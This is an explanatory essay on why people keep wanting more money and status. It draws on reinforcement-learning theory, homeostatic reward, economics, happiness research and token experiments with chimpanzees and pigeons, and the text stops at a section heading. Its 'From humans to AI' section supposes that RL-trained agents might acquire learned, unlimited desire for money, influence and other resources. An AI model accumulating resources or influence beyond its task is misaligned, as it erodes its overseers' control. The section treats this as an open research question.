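# Where the human appetite for ever more money and status comes from, and what of it would reappear in trained AI

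## Reward, learned value and the puzzle of money

Non-satiation means continuing to pursue more of something no matter how much of it one already has. People often show it toward money and social standing, and much less often toward food. After a large dinner, people do not want another and may find the smell of more food unpleasant, but after a large bonus they usually still want the next one. Some people who have saved enough to cover their living and medical expenses for life keep working to save more.

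Evolution can hardly have built in a taste for money itself. Coins are less than three thousand years old, and *Is Money Like Food?*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, rules out an innate hunger for money because money is too recent. That leaves two main explanations. People may learn to want money because it leads to so many other things they want, or money may serve an older drive to compare oneself with others. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because engineers train AI agents with methods that resemble animal learning, but nothing in that training repeats human evolution.

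### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal of success. The term refers to both a theory of animal behavior and a branch of computer science. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the history from Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments and Edward Thorndike's cats in puzzle boxes to the algorithms that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. Programs trained with those algorithms later played backgammon and chess at master level.

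In this theory, reward is the signal that training or an innate drive delivers at a given moment and that an agent learns from. Value is the future reward that the agent has learned to expect from a state, an object or an action. Eating bread gives a hungry person reward, while the bakery's sign gives none but has value for anyone who has bought bread there. People call both "rewarding" in everyday speech, which obscures the difference that matters most for explaining money.

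Agents learn value from their own mistakes of prediction. In temporal-difference learning, the method that Sutton and Barto introduced, the agent compares its estimates at two neighboring moments:

error = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives now, V(now) is the value the agent assigned to its present situation, and V(next) is the value of the situation that follows. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If the error is positive, things turned out better than the agent expected, and the agent raises V(now) by a fraction of the error. If the error is negative, the agent lowers V(now).

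Suppose a bell always rings just before a dish of food appears, and eating the food gives a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9, and let the animal correct each estimate by half of the error. The bell and the dish both start with a value of zero. On the first trial, the error at the bell is zero because the dish that follows it has no value yet. Then the animal eats, the error is 10, and the dish's value rises to 5. On the second trial, the bell leads to a dish with a value of 5, so the error at the bell is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the bell's value rises to 2.25. The bell has gained value although no food arrived while it rang. After many trials, the dish's value settles at 10 and the bell's at 9. If a light regularly came before the bell, its value would approach 8.1, and the arithmetic puts no limit on the length of such a chain.

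Something like this seems to happen in brains. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the formula with recordings from macaques' dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded cells fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for reward appeared. They fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. The cues can be quite arbitrary. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes experiments in which patterns on a monitor predicted drops of juice. With training, the dopamine signal moved from the juice to the earliest pattern that predicted it.

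Recordings of this kind show only a resemblance. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) intervened directly. They gave mice an odor followed by a pulse of light instead of food. The light made nerve fibers release dopamine in one small brain region. Cells in that region gradually began to respond to the odor, much as a stored value would. The dopamine neurons also began to respond to the odor, and their activity dipped when the pulse was omitted. When the researchers stimulated the value-like cells in mice without that training, dopamine followed the pattern that the temporal-difference formula predicts. The learned responses were small, about 5 percent of the response to unexpected water, perhaps because the artificial pulse was much weaker than a real reward.

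Researchers heavily dispute how far the dopamine theory holds. Dudhabhate and Costa list findings that fit it badly, including evidence that dopamine supports learning even without reward, and they expect researchers either to revise the theory substantially or to abandon it. The appeal of money could still be explained as learned in either case, because Pavlov showed that cues acquire power over behavior long before anyone recorded a dopamine neuron. The stronger claim that brains and AI systems run the same algorithm is more vulnerable to either outcome.

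### Where reward comes from

The formula takes the reward r as given, and in most AI training a designer sets it. Animals have no designer, and nothing outside them assigns rewards to their experiences. Sugar, for example, is rewarding only to a creature whose nervous system treats it as good. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* makes this point even about food and water, and supposes that evolution programmed the internal machinery that evaluates them.

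An innate drive is a source of reward that the genome builds into the brain, such as eating when hungry. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, describes the brain's reward function as having dozens of such entries, including the badness of pain. Learned value is the reward an agent comes to expect based on those entries. The two are not always separate. The taste of salt, for instance, may have some value from birth that experience then corrects.

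*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) offers a precise proposal for what the innate part computes for bodily needs. In this model, the body has a set point, or ideal level, for each quantity it regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and homeostatic reward is the drive before an event minus the drive after it. Food is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points.

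Take a single quantity, energy, with a set point of 100, and let drive be the square of the deficit. At a level of 60 the deficit is 40 and the drive is 1,600. A meal worth 20 units lifts the level to 80, where the drive is 400, so the meal earns 1,200. The same meal earns quite different amounts at other levels:

| Level before | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
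| 60 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 400 | −400 |

At 90, the meal takes the body as far above the set point as it had been below it, so the gain and the loss cancel. At 100, the body has no deficit to repair, and eating only does harm.

The squared distance from a set point is one of many possible drive functions, and it is workable. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained simulated four-legged animals on it, with small extra penalties for posture and effort. The animals learned to move their joints and forage for two kinds of food to keep two nutrients in balance.

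In real animals, the dependence of reward on bodily state is clearest with salt. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them avidly after losing sodium. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, tuned simulated agents until their choices between salts matched those of real rats. The same agents then reproduced the rats' dopamine responses to the taste of salt, which rise with deprivation and fall with satiety. The model has several adjustable parameters, so the match supports the general idea that reward depends on need better than it supports any exact formula.

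### Why such a reward must run out

A homeostatic reward cannot produce endless pursuit. If the animal at level 60 eats one meal after another, the first gives a reward of 1,200, the second 400, and the third −400. The most it can ever collect is 1,600, the drive it started with. This limit holds in general because each reward is the difference between two drives. When the rewards are added up, every intermediate drive appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. What remains is the starting drive minus the final drive, and drive cannot fall below zero. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) proves the bound for a reward based on squared needs, whatever the agent does and whether or not it discounts the future.

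When hunger returns overnight and the level falls from 100 to 80, the animal loses 400 on this accounting, and breakfast only restores what it lost. An animal can eat every day of its life without its total reward ever exceeding its starting drive. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, for an agent that discounts the future, maximizing this reward is equivalent to minimizing the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. Such an agent does best at 100 and gains nothing from a surplus.

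Because people do overeat, Keramati and Gutkin add to the theory a bonus reward for very fatty, sweet or salty food, which the animal gets regardless of need. If the bonus is 500 in the example, a meal at level 100 gives a net reward of 100 instead of −400, and the animal eats it. The next meal, at level 120, would increase drive by 1,200, which outweighs the 500 bonus, so the animal stops there. In their simulations, too, the agent with access to such food settled above its set point. A constant bonus raises the stopping point but doesn't remove it, because the penalty for excess keeps growing.

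Money has no such stopping point, because the body has no preferred amount of it and a second million does no physical harm that the first did not. Getting money also reduces no bodily deficit, so by the formula it should not be rewarding. Critics of the mid-century psychologist Clark Hull, who first proposed that reward is the reduction of drive, made a similar objection, that things like money plainly motivate people yet reduce no drive.

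Keramati and Gutkin argue that money gains its value as the bell did, because it predicts food and shelter and learning passes their reward back to it. This is a good explanation of why people want money at all, but a weaker one of why they don't stop wanting more. For a full animal, the bell predicts a meal that would now have a reward of −400, so if money only relayed the reward of the next meal, its appeal should fade after dinner. Foresight helps up to a point, since a well-fed person still needs to eat next year, but it does not obviously explain why someone who has already covered every foreseeable need would want more.

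*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports a suggestion by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals, which then work like the body's set points. That fits someone who saves for a house and relaxes once it is paid for. But it leaves unexplained why someone else reaches a goal and promptly sets a higher one, since nothing in the body fixes where the goal should be.

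### Two explanations

On the learning account, people keep wanting money because it has predicted so many different things. It has come before food, warmth, safety, medicine, entertainment and the goodwill of others, and a person who has had enough of one of these is usually still short of another. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called a stimulus with this kind of history a generalized conditioned reinforcer. Nothing in the account is specific to money, so influence and other generalized means (things useful for many different ends) should work in the same way.

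The evolutionary account instead proposes an innate comparative drive, whose reward depends on how one stands relative to others. If people want to have more than their neighbors, no fixed sum is sure to be enough, since the neighbors may get richer too. Money would then be a recent marker in a much older contest for status. Scientific American suggests roughly this when it likens the hunger for money to an evolved drive for status. Byrnes traces status-seeking largely to a related innate signal, Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when others, present or imagined, think well of them. The signal's proposed location in the hypothalamus is still a hypothesis, and the signal rewards being liked, which is not quite the same as ranking high.

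### From humans to AI

The two accounts give different forecasts for AI agents trained by reinforcement. If people keep wanting money because of how they learn, an agent that learns in a similar way might come to want its own generalized means without limit. If they keep wanting it because of what natural selection rewarded in their ancestors, a trained agent has no such ancestors. The transfer argument combines the two thoughts:

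1. Human non-satiation for money and status comes from value that learning attaches to means, or from comparative drives that evolution built in.
2. Reinforcement training in AI shares with humans the learning process that attaches value to means.
3. Reinforcement training in AI supplies no evolved comparative drive.
4. Therefore, of the two kinds of non-satiation, only the learned kind should be expected to reappear in AI agents trained by reinforcement.

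All three premises have critics. One objection to premise 1 can be that the two sources are so mixed in actual people that no one can tell which of them produces a given case of striving. Another can be that the list is incomplete, since an agent that merely plans well might keep acquiring resources because they would help it reach its goals, whatever they are, with no learned fondness for resources and no rivalry.

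The AI researcher Alex Turner defends premise 2. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, he argues that the way human reward circuitry produces human values is much better evidence about AI than the way evolution produced them. The dispute over dopamine counts against the premise, as does the fact that "reinforcement learning" refers to a family of algorithms, which need not all store value the way the animal with the bell does.

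The sharpest disagreement concerns premise 3. Byrnes accepts something close to it for agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning, arguing that they will have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately write one in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models are a harder case because they learn first by imitating human text, and Byrnes grants that they already behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. Byrnes leaves open whether that behavior would last in more powerful models. Training that pits agents against one another raises a separate doubt, since an agent that earns reward only by beating others may not need evolution to learn to compare itself with them.

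## What it means never to have enough

The transfer argument starts from the claim that humans are insatiable, so it depends on what "insatiable" means and how many people it describes. People use the word in at least five ways. In the table, x is the money a person has and u is utility, the economist's number for how strongly someone prefers an outcome. In the last row, x is income and h is reported happiness.

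| What people call insatiable | Example | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting more at any level | A billionaire would still accept a free $100 | u = x, or any other curve that always rises |
| Gains that shrink but never reach zero | A second $10,000 matters less than the first, but it matters | u = log x |
| A target that rises with each success | A saver reaches $100,000 and then aims for $120,000 | u = x − T below the target T, and 0 above it; T rises whenever x reaches it |
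| Saving against an uncertain future | A retiree saves for medical bills of unknown size | u = the chance that x covers every bill |
| Happiness that keeps rising with income | People who earn more report slightly better moods | h = a + b × log x |

Textbook economics assumes that people always want more. Someone may have enough bread or shoes, but a new want replaces each satisfied one, so a larger budget is always better. Economists rely on this assumption to prove some of their main results, including the existence of a competitive equilibrium, as Pettini (2014) explains in *Beyond Non-Satiation*. The assumption covers only what people prefer, so it fits a retired dentist who would gladly cash a surprise check but would not work a Saturday to earn it. That dentist does not show non-satiation, which requires continued pursuit.

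With the logarithmic curve, each doubling of wealth adds the same utility, about 0.69. Going from $5 million to $10 million adds as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, although it takes a hundred times as much money. Whether someone with this curve ever stops depends on how much effort it takes to get more. Suppose the effort of an hour's work reduces utility by 0.001. For a worker who earns $50 an hour, the pay adds about 50 divided by their wealth in dollars, so the effort outweighs the gain once their wealth passes $50,000. For an investor whose hour of work increases a fortune by 0.2 percent, the gain is about 0.002 whatever the size of the fortune, so there is never a reason to stop. When gains shrink this way, people keep working for more indefinitely only if their earning power grows along with their wealth.

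Someone with a rising target can still be satisfied at any one moment. The saver in the table gains nothing from the next dollar until T moves. But if T rises by 20 percent at each success, it stands at about $619,000 after ten successes, and the saver has never stayed satisfied for long. This counts as non-satiation, although in a single interview the saver would name a modest, finite goal. *Income and Happiness*, by the economist Richard Easterlin, argues that people's aspirations grow with their income over their lives. People don't foresee this, so they expect more happiness from future income than they will get.

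Saving against an uncertain future is non-satiation only in special cases. Suppose each further $500,000 halves the retiree's remaining risk of facing a bill too large to pay. The chance of being safe is then 75 percent at $1 million, 94 percent at $2 million and 99.9 percent at $5 million. Here more money always helps, but eventually it helps so little that another week of work isn't worth it. If there is a largest possible bill, money beyond that amount adds no safety. The retiree would keep saving forever only if the danger grew along with the savings.

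Happiness that keeps rising with income is different from non-satiation, although its curve has the same logarithmic shape. The curve shows how people feel at different incomes, not whether any of them are trying to earn more.

### Hobbes and Keynes

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described a danger that grows with a person's savings. He defined a person's power, in a passage reprinted in *Hobbes on Power*, as "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", so power can serve many different ends. In the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, he attributed to everyone a restless "desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He did not think this desire always came from greed, because even someone content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping it without acquiring more. His example was kings, who have the most power and still try to secure it with laws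 at home and wars abroad.

A rival can keep a king from ever having enough power. Suppose the king has power x, the rival has power y, and the king's chance of keeping the throne is x / (x + y). If both have 10, the chance is one half. The king can raise it to two thirds by doubling his power to 20, but if the rival does the same, it falls back to one half. Neither can safely stop, so the race can continue even if they don't enjoy power or victory. Hobbes also allowed for such enjoyment. He wrote that once kings are secure, they develop new desires, some for fame and others for ease or admiration.

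John Maynard Keynes thought that endless wants might come instead from the desire to be superior to others. His 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", which Pettini quotes at length, divides needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying those needs lifts them above others. Keynes expected that people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather devote their remaining energy to non-economic purposes. Relative needs might be insatiable, however, because the general level keeps rising. If a woman cares about the gap between her income and the average, a raise of $10,000 for everyone leaves that gap unchanged.

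Most economists who revisited the essay decades later thought its forecast was wrong. Pettini cites Robert Frank, who objected that Keynes had overlooked that human desire is boundless, and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that the economic system had created people's insatiable wants.

Keynes's desire for superiority clearly anticipates the comparative drive, although he did not say where the desire came from. Hobbes anticipates, less closely, the other explanation, that people want money and influence because these serve so many ends. His king works out that he needs more power, whereas someone who has learned to value power might keep seeking it without any such calculation. Hobbes's account is therefore at least as close to the objection that planning alone could produce endless acquisition as it is to this explanation.

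### How much money people say they want

Both thinkers assumed some form of endless wanting. *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) tested that assumption on 7,860 people across six continents. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life", whether or not it was realistic, and then chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. According to *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022), the lottery was meant to keep people from thinking about the long hours, risks or crimes that a fortune might require. Since every prize had the same odds, anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen the largest.

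Only a minority did so in any country, ranging from 8 to 39 percent. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. By contrast, most Americans said they would need at least €95 million, or roughly the $100 million prize, according to CORDIS's *Trending science*.

These sums are more modest than they sound, but they are well beyond what bodily needs require. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* repeats a calculation from the study: for a 38-year-old who lives to 78, $1 million comes to $25,000 a year. By the same arithmetic, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year.

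People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that focus more on the group and accept inequality more. Almost 40 percent of Indonesians chose it, compared with fewer than 20 percent of Britons. The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes exceptions such as China, where few people chose the top prize even though the country ranks high on both traits. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

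Most people turned down the larger prize even though it was free and just as likely, which is awkward for the textbook assumption. But nobody had to give up real money, and some may have thought that a huge fortune would spoil an ideal life or may not have wanted to look greedy. Choosing the larger prize is also ambiguous, because someone who would take $100 billion for free might be as unwilling as the retired dentist to work for it. Each participant answered only once, so the survey cannot detect whether someone who names $1 million today would name $10 million after getting it.

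Americans in a survey that ran from the 1970s to the early 1990s marked which of ten goods, such as a vacation home or a second car, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded from their answers that as incomes rose, people kept wanting about two more goods than they owned. Bain and Bongiorno reanalyzed the data from all 11,865 participants, rather than selected subgroups, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (2024). About a third of participants had no unfulfilled wants on the list, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

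A list of ten goods can't show whether people ever have enough, since someone who owns all ten may still want a yacht. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain replies that critics accepted the same list when it seemed to show insatiability, and adds that only about half of the participants said they wanted a lot of money. That share grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, which would be odd if the desire for wealth were a fixed part of human nature. Bain also quotes an economics professor who, when rejecting the work as a journal editor, said that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation.

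### Does happiness level off?

Researchers have put much more effort into the related question of whether money stops making people happier beyond a certain income. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analyzed some 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. People's ratings of their lives as a whole rose steadily with the logarithm of income. But their answers to yes-or-no questions about their mood the previous day, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt sad, improved only up to about $75,000 a year.

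Killingsworth (2021) found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*. He asked 33,391 employed Americans, on their phones at random moments, how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Across 1.7 million reports, average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

The two camps then worked on the problem together, with psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found both patterns in the phone data. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that. It kept rising for everyone else, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The older plateau came largely from the yes-or-no questions.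 Most well-paid people already gave the most positive answers available, so the questions could identify unhappy people but not measure differences among happy ones.

Even this reconciliation may be wrong. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the team took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the phone data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump abruptly at that income. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, the evidence that it flattens was weak even for unhappy people.

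Whether life satisfaction stops rising with income may depend on the country. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) analyzed surveys of more than a million people, using algorithms that assume no particular curve. Life satisfaction leveled off above a household income, adjusted for household size, of about £40,000 in the United Kingdom and €50,000 in Germany, but it did not level off in the United States.

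Very little is known about the very rich. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* reports a later comparison by Killingsworth, in which life satisfaction averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale among people with low incomes and close to 6 among millionaires and members of the Forbes 400. The figures for the wealthy came from older studies that did not measure moods. They may also be based on few people, since Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on millionaires as a single sample of 49 from the 1983 Forbes list.

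A general plateau in happiness at $75,000 now looks unlikely, at least for Americans, but happiness rises slowly with income. In the phone data, median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

### Wanting more and being happier

These curves relate happiness to income and may not show what people want. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, Killingsworth suggests that the wealthy would eventually stop chasing higher incomes if the gains in happiness dwindled. On his logarithmic curve, an extra $10,000 raises happiness about seven times as much for someone who earns $25,000 as for someone who earns $200,000, but a 10 percent raise increases it equally for both. That would explain why people keep striving for more if they sought money in proportion to the happiness it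 brings. Economists sometimes reason in the other direction, that higher incomes must make people happier because people pursue them.

Both inferences conflate decision utility, which is whatever a person's choices maximize, with experience utility, which is how good the person feels. Ahuvia (2008) separates the two in *If money doesn't make us happy*, imagining a gambler who knows the odds, plays anyway and ends up homeless. By definition the gambler has maximized decision utility, however miserable the result. People may seek income for prestige or a secure old age even if neither improves their mood, and they may overrate the brief pleasure of a purchase. Ahuvia also proposes that people evolved desires to store resources, attract partners and manage social relationships, and considers the last of these the most important. Ahuvia wrote when most researchers thought that money beyond basic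 needs barely affected happiness. Later findings make it less puzzling that people keep seeking money, but the distinction between the two kinds of utility still applies.

People's behavior at work suggests that it matters in practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier but Not at Work* describes another study by Killingsworth, in which higher earners were happier in their free time, but most were no happier while working. They also worked longer hours, which left them less time to enjoy the money. Perhaps they misjudge what will make them happy or want something from the job other than a good mood, but we can't tell which from their happiness scores.

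The lottery survey also counts against the inference. If happiness rises with money without limit, and people want whatever makes them happiest, nearly everyone should have chosen $100 billion, but most people chose far less.

Most of these studies compare people with different incomes, which leaves the cause unclear, since cheerful people may simply earn more. Lotteries provide better evidence because luck decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, compared large-prize winners in Sweden with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading, while the effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. So money probably improves how people judge their lives, and they do not fully get used to it. But these results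 don't show whether the winners still wanted more money, since a lastingly satisfied winner may want to win again and a dissatisfied one may have lost interest.

### Some people stop and others do not

If many people name a finite sum and others take as much as they can get, an explanation of non-satiation has to account for the difference. The transfer argument requires only that some people be insatiable, but this difference still weakens it somewhat. Everyone learns to value money, yet most people in most countries say that $10 million or less would be enough. Learning alone evidently does not make everyone want money without limit, so something about a person's history or circumstances must also matter.

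The traits of the people who chose the top prize do not clearly support either explanation. They cared more than others about power and success, which is what we would expect if they wanted to stand above their neighbors. But Hobbes used "power" to mean the means to everything else, and someone who has learned to value such means would give the same answer. They also tended to be young, which fits a third explanation, since the young have a longer future to insure.

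Some of the people the survey counted as satisfied may be the hardest to understand, if their targets rise whenever they reach them. A good theory would have to explain why those targets rise.

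## Money as a learned means to many ends

B. F. Skinner's explanation of money starts with reinforcers, which are consequences that make an animal more likely to repeat what it just did. Food is a reinforcer without training. A conditioned reinforcer starts out neutral and becomes effective because it regularly comes before something like food, as a bell rung before each meal does. Psychologists call it a token if it is an object the animal can exchange, such as a poker chip that buys grapes.

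A chip that buys only grapes should lose its appeal once a chimpanzee has had enough grapes. In 1953 Skinner argued that a generalized conditioned reinforcer, such as money, does not have this limit because it has been followed by many different rewards. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons’ Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, note that he also discussed other people's attention and approval, which are followed by a wide range of rewards too. The theory could therefore explain how people learn at least part of their desire for status.

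The claim has a modest and a bold version. In the modest version, DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) say in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* that generalized reinforcers should be stronger and more durable because at least one relevant need is likely to be active when the animal exchanges them. This fits a person who wants money because there is usually something to buy. Lea and Webley, in *Money as tool, money as drug*, describe the bold version, in which the reinforcer's effect becomes independent of all the needs behind it. Only this version fits a person who lacks nothing and wants money just as much. Skinner came close to it in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, when he wrote that money reinforces people "even when they do not exchange it for other things".

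### The odds that a coin is useful

A simple calculation illustrates the modest version. Suppose a person has ten independent needs, each active 30 percent of the time. A token that serves only one of them is useless 70 percent of the time. A token that serves two is useless only when both needs are inactive, which happens 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A token that serves all ten is useless only about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰), so it is worth having at almost any moment even though each need is usually inactive.

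This result depends heavily on the needs being independent. If all ten rose and fell together, the general token would be useless 70 percent of the time, as often as the token for one good. The result also depends on how often people lack things. Someone with a full pantry and good insurance might feel each need only 1 percent of the time, which would make even the general token useless 90 percent of the time. Lowering that figure to 3 percent would take about 350 separate needs of this kind. Rich people do develop new wants, but the calculation works best for people who are often short of something.

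There is a larger gap. So far the calculation covers only one coin. If each active need takes one coin a day to satisfy, the chance that another coin will be of any use that day falls quickly:

| Coins already in hand | Chance that one more meets a need today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 9 | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 0% |

People nearly always want some money because it is useful for many things. That usefulness does not explain why someone with ten coins wants an eleventh that day, let alone why someone with 999,999 coins wants one more.

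### Chimpanzees and pigeons with tokens

In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe published experiments in which chimpanzees chose between yellow poker chips, which bought water, and black ones, which bought peanuts. According to DeFulio and colleagues, Wolfe deprived the animals of either food or water for 16 hours, switching between the two every two days. All three chimpanzees generally chose the chip that bought what they lacked. The effect was even stronger in other animals that had gone 24 hours without one good and had just had plenty of the other. So the appeal of a token that buys only one good does depend on the need for that good, as Skinner assumed.

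For decades, few researchers tested whether a token for several goods escapes this dependence. DeFulio and colleagues could find only a few earlier attempts, and their results were weak and short-lived. For their own experiment, DeFulio and colleagues placed six pigeons in a chamber with food at one end and water at the other. The tokens were small lights that a pigeon switched on by pecking a key. Green lights bought food, red bought water, and white bought either.

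In one experiment, pigeons that were short of water but had free grain in their home cages could earn red tokens, which bought only water, or white tokens, which bought water or food. Each token took one peck to earn. The pigeons earned on average 3.65 white tokens for every red one, yet they spent nearly all the white ones on water. The option of buying food can hardly have mattered much, so perhaps the white tokens had become more attractive because of their history with both goods. The pigeons varied too much for this to be more than a hint. One earned ten white tokens for each red one, while another earned only about a third as many white tokens as red.

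Changing the number of pecks needed to earn a token gave clearer results. When the pigeons were hungry and the requirement for green and red tokens rose from 1 peck to 25, they stopped earning those tokens and used white ones, which still took one peck. When only the requirement for white tokens rose, it had to go much higher, up to 100 pecks for some birds, before demand for them fell by a comparable amount.

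Tan and Hackenberg ran a similar experiment with six other pigeons, and the result supported Skinner less well. This time, the pigeons had to earn all their food and water during the sessions in which they chose between two kinds of token. They preferred food tokens to general tokens, and general tokens to water tokens. The order was the same when the researchers offered each kind of token alone and measured how much work it could require before the pigeons sharply reduced the number they earned. On a common scale, the limit was about 331 for food tokens, 215 for general tokens and 99 for water tokens.

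A general token was evidently not always stronger than a token for one good. It may have been weaker than the food token partly because the pigeons had to make an extra peck to choose what to buy. But they used general tokens sensibly, spending most of them on water when the alternative was a food token and on food when it was a water token.

Neither experiment tested general tokens under the conditions where Skinner's account predicts their greatest advantage. In the ten-needs calculation, the general token does better because a token for one good is often useless. DeFulio's pigeons were short of the same thing for weeks, so the matching token was always useful, and Tan and Hackenberg's pigeons had to earn both goods every day. DeFulio and colleagues acknowledge that their general tokens were closer to single-need tokens than to truly general ones. A better test would make hunger and thirst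 vary unpredictably between when a pigeon earns a token and when it spends it.

### What happened when the animals had plenty

What animals do once they already own tokens is the more important evidence on the question of the eleventh coin. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of Wolfe's work at Yale, describes six young chimpanzees that learned to buy grapes by putting white poker chips into a slot machine. They then learned to earn chips by lifting a weighted handle, and worked for chips as readily as for grapes. Soon after Wolfe's experiments, John Cowles used food tokens as rewards in learning tasks. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both men's work as evidence that chimpanzees respond similarly to a token and to the food it stands for.

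Moos, a six-year-old male chimpanzee, worked much less for chips when he already had some. When he started with none, he almost always lifted an 18-pound handle at least 100 times in ten minutes to earn them. He once earned 185 in that time, brushing each chip to the floor rather than waste time picking it up. But he and another chimpanzee, Bimba, worked fastest at the beginning and slowed with each minute. The experimenter doubted that they were simply tired, and tried giving Moos 30 chips before he started. Moos then lifted the handle only 13 times in ten minutes, and several repetitions gave the same result.

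So Moos worked less for tokens when he already had some. He did not seem to be aiming for a fixed number of chips. If he had wanted 100, a gift of 30 should have left him 70 to earn, but he stopped with 43. Perhaps free chips made the work seem less worthwhile. The chips in this test bought only grapes, and an animal might respond differently to a token that buys many goods. Still, the result is direct evidence that an animal can learn to value a token and take into account how many it has.

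The chimpanzees also did not hoard chips for their own sake. When they saved chips, they did so to buy food later. A male named Velt worked only when he could spend each chip at once, and he stopped when he had to wait an hour. Moos and Bimba were willing to earn chips that they could not spend until the next day, but they expected to spend them promptly when the time came. A female named Bula took nearly all the chips in a cage she shared with Bimba, and when the machine arrived she bought one slice of orange after another.

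The pigeons' saving had an equally practical purpose. In DeFulio's experiments, a bird had to make a number of pecks to open an exchange period in which it could spend its tokens. If opening an exchange takes 50 pecks and earning each token takes one, a pigeon that saves one token makes 51 pecks for its drink, while one that saves five makes 55 pecks for five drinks, or 11 each. The birds saved more tokens when opening an exchange took more pecks, and they saved much less when the token lights stayed dark. But a chamber could hold at most a dozen tokens, and the birds earned new ones only after spending the old, so no pigeon could build up a large stock.

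Wolfe's chimpanzees at first grabbed brass slugs, which bought nothing, as eagerly as poker chips, which they could exchange for grapes. Within a few days, even the slowest learner could tell the two apart. Three of the females then left the slugs on the floor while they stole chips from one another, and none of the animals would work for slugs. This shows that chimpanzees notice what a token is worth. It doesn't show how long they would keep wanting a token that had lost its value, because the slugs had never bought anything.

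Experiments at a psychiatric hospital in Illinois came somewhat closer to testing that. Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin paid long-term patients in tokens for looking after themselves, taking part in activities and doing jobs. Allen and Kupfer (2023), in *Token Reinforcement*, explain that the researchers sometimes took the tokens away or handed out unpaired ones, and found that the patients' behavior depended on the tokens they earned for it. This is evidence against the idea that a rewarded habit continues without the reward. It is weaker evidence about hoarding, since someone can stop working for tokens and still refuse to give up the ones already saved.

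One monkey did sometimes trade tokens that got him nothing he wanted. Trader, a psychologist's capuchin, learned to exchange white chips for banana, blue for peanuts, red for orange and green for bread. He disliked bread and would not eat it, but he occasionally handed over a green chip anyway, or a yellow one that bought nothing, usually after eating a lot of his favorite food. Natural History jokes that he liked making a deal for its own sake. He was only one animal, and he may just have been playing or seeking attention, but his trading when full is a possible example of continuing to use a means after it has stopped serving its purpose.

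### Fifty years of needs

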